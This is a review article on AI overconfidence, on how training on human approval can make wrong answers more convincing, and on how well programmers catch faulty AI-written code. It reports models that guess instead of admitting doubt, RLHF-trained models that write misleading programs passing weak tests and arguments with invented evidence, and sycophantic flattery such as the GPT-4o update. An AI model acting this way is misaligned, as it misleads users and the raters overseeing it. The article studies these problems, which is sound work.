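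The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in wording and length. Their confidence rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, from bare answers to short explanations to long ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare answers came with only a phrase such as "I am sure", about nine words in all. Longer explanations did not help participants judge which answers were right, as their AUC was about the same with long explanations (0.54) as with none (0.57). Much of the length of a typical chatbot answer may therefore make it more persuasive without making it easier to check.

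The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In this subset, calibration and AUC improved. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, since recognizing that an answer is doubtful does not provide a better one. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and those given trivia questions were told not to look anything up, whereas a programmer with documentation open has evidence besides the wording.

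### When guessing pays

Developers could train models to express uncertainty, but most of the tests they use reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

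To see why this penalty works, let *p* be the chance that the model's best answer is right. Answering earns one point with probability *p* and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Declining earns 0 points, so answering is better only if its expected score is positive. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0. The two *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*.

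A mistake loses one point when *t* = 0.5 and nine points when *t* = 0.9. (For *t* = 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Setting *t* to 0 removes the penalty and restores the usual scoring. Several school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers similarly.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used AI benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which checks whether a change to a program passes that program's tests. They argue that adding a few benchmarks for invented facts won't help much as long as the well-known ones reward guessing.

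### Objections to the proposal

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy. If Sánchez's results were scored with *t* = 0.9, each wrong answer would lose 9 points, and GPT-5.6-sol's 102 right and 21 wrong answers would score 102 − 189 = −87. Its confidence never fell below 90%, so declining to answer below that level would not change its score. Fable 5's 110 right and 13 wrong answers would score −7, but declining below 90% would leave 92 right and 5 wrong, for a score of 47. Neither model was told of any penalty, and a model trained under one might state its confidence differently.

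Some errors come from a model's method of answering rather than from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. They attribute this to a model poorly suited to the task and note that a later model, which spells the word out first, gets it right, so the remedy here is a better method.

Test scoring may also be a smaller cause of overconfidence than training. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the models' inflated stated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether an answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably. The paper suggests that post-training, including training on human approval, may strengthen this bias. That is compatible with the guessing argument, since a training reward can favor confident guesses just as a test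 can. But new scoring rules for public tests might then leave the bias in place. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that changing a test affects training directly only where developers also train on it.

A programmer's question often leaves out the library version or the error message, and the best response may be to ask for it. A scheme with only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" cannot classify a request for clarification, or an answer that is right except for one doubtful option. Kalai and colleagues accept that their categories are incomplete but argue that three are better than two.

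### Whether the tests have changed

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions based on the argument of Kalai and colleagues. Software engineering is one of its six fields, with questions such as which type of error JavaScript throws when a program tries to delete a property in a certain way. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining to answer 0, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. Overall scores run from −100 to 100.

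Of the 36 models in the first round, only three scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but came first, with a score of 4.8, because it declined more often.

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and publishes the test, later added it to its main index of model ability. That revision of the index also removed three older tests, including one of competition programming, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes how Anthropic also reports net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) for its own models.

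Coding tests have changed less. On SWE Atlas and FrontierCode 2.0, an agent that admits it has no reliable solution scores no better than one that submits a bad solution. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a project's maintainer would merge a change.

### Whether newer models admit uncertainty

In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. In 2025, about 49% of GPT-5's answers were wrong. This comparison understates the progress because the questions are now harder on average, after the publisher removed those that most models could answer.

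Most of this gain comes from knowing more. Of the 21% of questions that Fable 5.2 does not get right, it still answers more than half wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Two versions of Gemini 4 do so only 4% of the time, but they also get fewer questions right. Their net scores are no higher than 64, the third-best result, so they can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Which model is preferable depends on how serious a mistake is. If each wrong answer loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores higher, but if each loses nine, its score would be about −29, worse than if it had declined every question.

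In the original version of the test, models were told that they should answer only if confident and that declining was better than being wrong. People asking about a bug rarely add such instructions, so models may decline less often in ordinary use. The models also had no access to documentation or the web.

Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also invented facts slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score.

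A model can decline more questions without giving fewer acceptable answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined about 31% and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and was wrong on 59%. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and a programmer whose questions are declined that often will soon switch to another tool.

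Training can teach models to decline questions instead of answering wrongly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The reward needs careful tuning. *KARL* (2026) found that several earlier methods made models decline more but also noticeably less accurate, and that in one unstable setup the model quickly learned to decline everything. On a set of factual questions, KARL's own method cut one small model's rate of invented answers by 38.6% and raised its accuracy by 4.0%.

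KGHaluBench recommends that a model that declines to answer should also tell the user where to find reliable information. This would suit programming questions, since official documentation answers many of them. If the model names the relevant page and the one setting it is unsure about, the programmer knows what to check and where.

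## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know something, but most models are also trained on human approval, which may have the opposite effect. If a rater mistakes a wrong answer for a right one and rates it highly, training makes the model more likely to write similar answers.

### The argument step by step

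The argument starts from the premise that raters reward answers that look right to them. The assumption is that they judge mostly by reading, because they have little time or no means to test the answer. A rater who ran every program on well-chosen inputs would come much closer to rewarding accuracy.

Some wrong answers look right to raters, and how many depends on the raters' skill. An experienced Python programmer will seldom accept a false claim about loops but may accept one about an unfamiliar library. For training to make wrong answers more convincing, the raters' mistakes must also follow a pattern. If raters tend to trust long answers or precise figures, a model can learn to produce them, but it would learn nothing from mistakes made at random.

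Training then strengthens whatever wins approval. It will make wrong answers more convincing if the model can improve the look of its answers more easily than their accuracy. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that raters accept, and *f* the share of wrong answers they accept (the false acceptance rate). Then

approval = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so that they approve 60% of answers overall. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points would raise overall approval by four points, but raising the approval rate for wrong answers by ten points would raise it by five. At 95% accuracy, the same rise in approval of wrong answers would add only half a point. The incentive to make wrong answers convincing is therefore strongest on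 questions that the model often gets wrong and the raters cannot judge.

RLHF can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Standard RLHF rewards the model for high predicted ratings and penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. At the best balance between the two, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the predicted rating and *β* the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model at first writes a correct answer four times as often as a wrong but more impressive one. If the wrong answer's predicted rating is one point higher and *β* is 0.5, its odds relative to the correct answer rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, so the trained model writes the wrong answer almost twice as often as the correct one.

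### An experiment with stories and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the argument by having people judge a model's output from before and after training. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025.

In the reading task, a small model based on Llama 2 answered a question about a long text by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

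In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. In both tasks, judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

For the reading task, the researchers trained two reward models, one on ratings of similar arguments and one on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code. In a pilot study, the students had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63).

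| Task | Reward | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's summary gives the increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, false acceptance rose by about 59% in the first row and 62% in the last. Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while accuracy hardly changed.

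The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so students had to rely more on their tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student tried, but after training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the student's tests, even though the model had not been given those tests. In one such case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

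The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In the reading task, the earlier model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and included invented evidence, such as statistics, that judges found more convincing.

### Faults in the experiment

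Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from bugs in the training code. They posted the critique in December 2025, and it later appeared in the blog track of ICLR 2026.

The most serious bugs affected the reading task. The reward model was not given the text the questions were about, so it could not tell a true argument from an invented one. The language model was given only the first few hundred words of each text. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be settled from that excerpt. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the language model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. In the approval formula, the bugs held *a* close to 50%, so the model could gain approval only by making its arguments sound better.

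They then corrected the version that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

In a further run, they cut the texts again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. The model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, unlike in their rerun of the original code. This counts against their claim that the missing text alone caused the drop in accuracy, and means the older model or its instructions must have contributed.

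The researchers did not repeat the study with human judges. The model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody knows whether people would find those answers more convincing than before.

The programming task had milder faults. The code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or word fragments), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

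Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because human raters with little time cannot check a long document either. They added that many companies also train on shortened texts, and they stood by their claim. The reply is reasonable for the reward model, which stands in for a hurried rater, but weaker for the language model, since a developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally let the model read it. The original paper did not mention either limit.

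Chandna and colleagues accept that the general incentive is clear in theory and has caused problems in real products, although in those cases developers trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

People did accept more wrong output from the trained models, and the critique does not change that finding. It shows that when accuracy is hard to improve, training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, but it does not show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critique weakens the programming result less than the reading result, but the programming result came from rewarding the model for passing weak tests, not from human ratings.

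### Agreement with users

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A programmer who writes "the bug must be in the database code" may get a detailed reply that builds on this guess even though the bug is somewhere else.

Raters seem to encourage sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users even when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data published by Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose well-written agreement over a correct answer. The paper also describes a study of 17 models in which post-training for human preferences increased sycophancy, while greater size and training in reasoning made models more resistant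 to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this increase mathematically and proposes a change to training that keeps agreement from rising above its earlier level.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

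OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reaction.

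OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case cannot show how much the ratings contributed. It also published no figures on whether the new version made more factual errors. Still, users' approval supported releasing a model that OpenAI judged unacceptable within days.

Newer models are better at resisting pressure from users. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent the same scripted conversations to 60 models from 13 companies. In each, a user pushes for something over four messages, which stay the same whatever the model replies. One user claims to teach math, insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous when corrected. Others want a fake doctor's note or encouragement for a bad business plan.

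Models gave way in 22% of the conversations based on the first three scripts and 34% of those based on six later ones. More capable models gave way less often (correlations of −0.64 and −0.69). On the later scripts, the rate ranged from 7% for Anthropic's models to 58% for Meta's. Much of the difference between companies comes from one script, in which a student plans to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop. Many models warned the student twice and then apologized for the warnings. These models said nothing false, and some readers would call the apology kind.

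Only two of the nine scripts concern a factual error, and Parikh selected the later scripts because models differed on them. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often models give way in ordinary use. The study also does not show which part of training made newer models firmer. But its results make it hard to argue that continued training on approval must make models more and more agreeable, since companies have released firmer models while still using human feedback.

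### Whether more persuasive models are less accurate

The largest experiments on this relationship concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked with models, most of which had instructions to change the person's mind about a political issue. An AI fact-checker scored more than 466,000 of the models' claims, and its scores correlated well (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate.

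Of eight instructions, the one to supply facts and evidence made AI the most persuasive. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

One part of the study closely resembles training on approval. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, they had open models write at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy is small, but the researchers used the reward model only to choose among replies, whereas RLHF changes the language model itself.

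The difference was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions differed in their post-training, but OpenAI had not disclosed how.

Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. In the most persuasive conditions, models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them (six or seven) were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, and 16.0% of them (about one) were inaccurate. The models probably made more errors because they ran out of accurate things to say or had less reliable knowledge of the details they added.

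A follow-up paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the importance of quantity. Models changed more minds than elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had practiced against the AI. The debaters' replies originally averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

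Evidence can also persuade people of the truth. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI tried to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The conversations had much less effect when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Making the conversations about half as long made no detectable difference. But models can also argue for conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told models to make the strongest possible case for one and, in most of the experiments, allowed them to invent evidence.

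*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that the truth has an advantage on technical questions. It might have one because these questions, unlike political ones, usually have a right answer. Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability by themselves, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen.

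When participants did not learn the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their first answer. Of the strategies the researchers examined, flattery was most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

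The participants, many of them psychology students, were told not to look anything up. A programmer who runs the suggested code gets some of the feedback they lacked.

These experiments suggest that persuasiveness and accuracy have no fixed relationship. A model with good evidence can be both persuasive and accurate. But training that rewards a model for changing minds or pleasing people improves its accuracy only when accuracy helps earn the reward.

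### Rewards from running the code

For code, developers can replace the human rater with a set of tests. A confident tone or tidy explanation doesn't affect whether a program passes, so training doesn't reward the model for making a faulty program look better to a reader. A faulty program earns a reward only if the tests miss the fault.

Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment that rewarded programs only for passing all of a puzzle's tests (34 on average) instead of the two easiest. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the weaker reward. The students also became more confident and better calibrated in their judgments. Both versions of the training probably shared the cut-off descriptions and the limit on program length, so the difference is unlikely to come from those faults and more likely to come from the stronger tests.

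One of the puzzles shows how a wrong program can pass weak tests. Each customer in line for a 25-ruble movie ticket has a single bill of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money, and the program must work out whether everyone can get the right change. A faulty program might track only the total in the till and answer "yes" if it always covers the change due. It would correctly answer "yes" for bills of 25, 25 and 50, and "no" for 25 and 100. But it would also answer "yes" for 25, 25, 50, 50 and 100, even though the clerk would have only two 50-ruble bills when the last customer arrives and could not give 75 rubles in change.

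If the first two cases are the only tests, the faulty program earns the same reward as a correct one. Suppose 20 of every 100 programs a model writes are correct, and 24 of the 80 wrong ones pass the tests. Training then rewards 44 programs, more than half of them wrong. If stricter tests let only two of the wrong programs through, training rewards 22 programs, 20 of them correct. Weak tests do the most damage on hard problems, where the model writes few correct programs, so most of the programs that pass may be wrong.

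Like the benchmarks that reward guessing, pass-or-fail tests give no credit for admitting doubt. They also don't reward good explanations. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, its accuracy rose but its arguments were generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure. A developer who wants clear explanations as well as correct code needs another reward for the text, usually one based on human ratings. OpenAI says that when choosing its rewards, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Training may therefore shape the code in an answer mainly through tests and the explanation mainly through ratings.

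## How well programmers spot wrong answers

Human ratings can discourage only the faults that raters notice. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 programmers judge short pieces of AI-written code to measure how many faults they missed.

### An experiment with assertions

A postcondition assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. If the statement is false when Python reaches that line, the program stops with an error. For a function that takes two numbers, `a` and `b`, and returns the larger as `ret`, `assert ret >= a and ret >= b` is correct but incomplete, because a faulty function that always returned a million would usually pass. Some researchers hope that programmers will one day review a few assertions instead of reading a whole AI-written program. This only works if programmers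 can tell good assertions from bad ones.

Kaufman and Murali took 26 short functions from HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI built to test language models. Each function came with one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by older OpenAI models for an earlier study. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one correct result.

Two-thirds of the participants were professional developers, and each participant judged ten items. Each item showed a function, its documentation and an assertion. In four of the five conditions, it also showed an AI-written comment explaining the assertion. The comment either matched the assertion exactly or described a check that was stricter, looser, or stricter in some ways and looser in others. Participants assumed that the function was right, decided whether the assertion described it correctly, and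 rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and accepted the other 51% as correct. Their confidence averaged about 4 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether their own judgment was right or wrong, so they could not have used it to decide which judgments to check again.

The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but they found no overall benefit. When comments left out part of what the assertion checked, 54.3% of judgments were right, compared with 62.7% without any comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. Confidence still rose, from 3.99 to 4.25.

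The researchers noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions while analyzing the comments. They had not planned to study it, but it is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### A wrong assertion that reads well

One of the functions, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. This was its incorrect assertion, in which `l1` and `l2` are the two lists:

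```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The code seems to cover every requirement in the documentation. The result should be sorted, and the code uses `sorted`. The elements should be common to both lists, and the code takes each value in `l1` that is also in `l2`. They should be unique, and the code checks for a count of 1.

Now take the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. The function returns [1], which is right. To check the assertion, Python builds a second list by going through `l1`:

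1. The first 1 is in `l2`, and `ret` contains exactly one 1, so Python keeps it.
2. The second 1 passes the same two tests, so Python keeps it too.
3. The 2 is not in `l2`, so Python drops it.

The second list is [1, 1], which does not equal [1], so the program stops with an error even though the function's output is correct. The fault is in the condition, which removes nothing because `ret.count(value)` counts copies in the returned list, and that list never has repeats.

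Trying the two examples in the function's documentation would not have exposed the wrong assertion, because the first list in each has no repeats and the assertion passes. A programmer who trusted the assertion might later break the correct function by changing it to return [1, 1].

Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. This was the largest such gap. Participants were more skeptical of the assertions for a function that matches parentheses, where 82% rejected the wrong one and only 18% accepted the correct one. These percentages are rough because each assertion had about 14 judges on average.

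### What a review achieves

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 assertions, 90% of them correct, and programmers review them as accurately as in the experiment.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assertions | 665 | 235 | 900 |
| Wrong assertions | 51 | 49 | 100 |

Of the 716 accepted assertions, 51 are wrong, so the review has lowered the share of wrong assertions from 10% to 7.1%. It has also rejected 26% of the correct assertions. These make up 83% of all rejections, and someone will spend time rewriting them.

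In general, with *a* for accuracy and *h* and *f* for the acceptance rates of correct and wrong items, as in the approval formula,

share wrong among those accepted = (1 − *a*) × *f* / (*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

If two reviewers made their mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would lower the share to 5.0%, but would also reject 45% of the correct assertions. Their mistakes probably would not be independent, since nearly everybody misjudges an assertion like the one for `common`.

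Two different weaknesses could produce these results. Suppose a reviewer scores each assertion by how right it looks and accepts those above some cutoff. The reviewer could have a tendency to accept, meaning that the cutoff is low, or poor discrimination, meaning that the scores for right and wrong assertions largely overlap. Changing the cutoff would not fix poor discrimination.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It usually assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width and measures the distance between them as

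*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Here *d*′ is about 0.6. Zero would mean no ability to tell right from wrong, and a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2 could get 84% of both kinds right. The programmers did lean towards accepting. But if they had used a neutral cutoff with the same discrimination, they would have judged only about 62% of each kind correctly. In the example, 6.4% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong, and reviewers would reject 38% of the correct ones. Urging reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore gain little unless it also changed how they checked.

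AI reviewers have done far better on a different task. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models that had to explain and fix any fault accepted 0.8% of buggy programs and rejected 16.0% of correct ones. If 90% of programs were correct, about 0.1% of those accepted would be wrong. However, the researchers had planted the bugs, which may be easier to find than mistakes a model makes by itself.

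### How programmers reasoned

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions, including `common`. These programmers got 11 of 50 judgments wrong, a lower error rate than the main group's, even though three of the five functions were among the most misleading. Having to explain themselves may have made them more careful.

In 31 of the 50 cases, participants read the English description first and then used the code to confirm what they expected. They often matched each requirement in the description with a part of the assertion. This works well when an assertion leaves something out. For example, one wrong assertion did not check that all the inputs were whole numbers, and participants could see that the requirement was missing. The method works badly for `common`, where nothing is missing but one part has no effect.

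Others traced the data through the code or tried an example. A counterexample such as [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] proves an assertion wrong, but participants seldom looked for one unless they already had doubts. They judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times and used a counterexample in 18 of those cases, 14 times to confirm a doubt they already had. Programmers are therefore unlikely to test a wrong assertion this way if it seems right to them. Intuition played a part in 12 judgments, and 7 of those were wrong.

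### Whether explanations help

The comments in Kaufman and Murali's experiment described an assertion without arguing for it, but chatbots usually also give reasons why their answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 125 high school graduates. Each participant judged eight AI answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

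| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against the answer really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points without raising acceptance of wrong ones. The summary raised the first figure slightly and lowered the second slightly. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and participants rated it the most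 helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People got 72.5% of the questions right when they saw the AI's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its answers, while the AI alone got 60%. With explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. Explanations may have helped so much because an LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to check the reasoning.

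A study that reports only overall accuracy can miss an increase in false acceptance. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) showed this with 14 AI models as judges. When the models read plausible explanations, their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. They also accepted more of the right answers, which offset most of the loss in overall accuracy.

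### Finding errors in familiar and unfamiliar code

Programmers find errors more easily when they wrote the code themselves, and when they know it contains errors. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers solve one small Java task alone, solve another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The experimenter then planted errors in the programs for all three tasks, such as an addition changed to a subtraction, and asked participants to find them by reading the code.

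| Code | Errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had recognized 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, but only 34.3% of those in the chatbot-assisted code. The chatbot had saved them about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching for errors, though each task was a single function. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially.

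The experimenter introduced errors by changing code that participants had just finished, but a model's errors are there from the start, so nobody has a correct version to remember. Programmers may also have no reason to look for them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security flaws in AI code without being told about them. One noticed that a profile-update page took the user's identity from the submitted form, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The second asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

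A failing test shows programmers that code is wrong, so they don't have to notice the fault themselves. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted small bugs in correct AI code for 917 students on a beginners' course. The students could see which test had failed, and they were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own unclear prompt. The students were repairing code they knew to be faulty, which is easier than noticing a fault.

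Warnings and bonuses help less. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-English accounts of AI data analyses. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay. The participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to spot. For example, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and half the group noticed. In a second survey, which split the AI's account into separate steps, eight of nine people noticed the same flaw. The groups were tiny, but the clearer layout seems to have helped where the warning had not.

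*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) draws a distinction that may explain this. People can be overconfident about the model, or about their own ability to catch its errors. A warning addresses only overconfidence about the model, because someone can accept that AI makes mistakes and still believe they would notice one.

### Experience, time and attention

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Most of their participants had between one and ten years of experience, so the result may not hold for more experienced programmers. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale needed 37% less time per error, but each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time.

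Knowing the answer to the particular question seems to matter more than years of experience. When Palod and colleagues' participants saw only the AI's answer, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly on problems they said they could solve at once, and 46.7% on problems they could not solve. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) found that complete beginners understood AI-written code in only 32.5% of tasks, and that bugs made them more likely to misunderstand it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people who knew chatbots well or trusted them more were worse at finding the right answer.

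Professional developers do not always agree on whether a bug fix is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 proposed fixes, with five judgments for each. All five agreed on 62.4% of the fixes.

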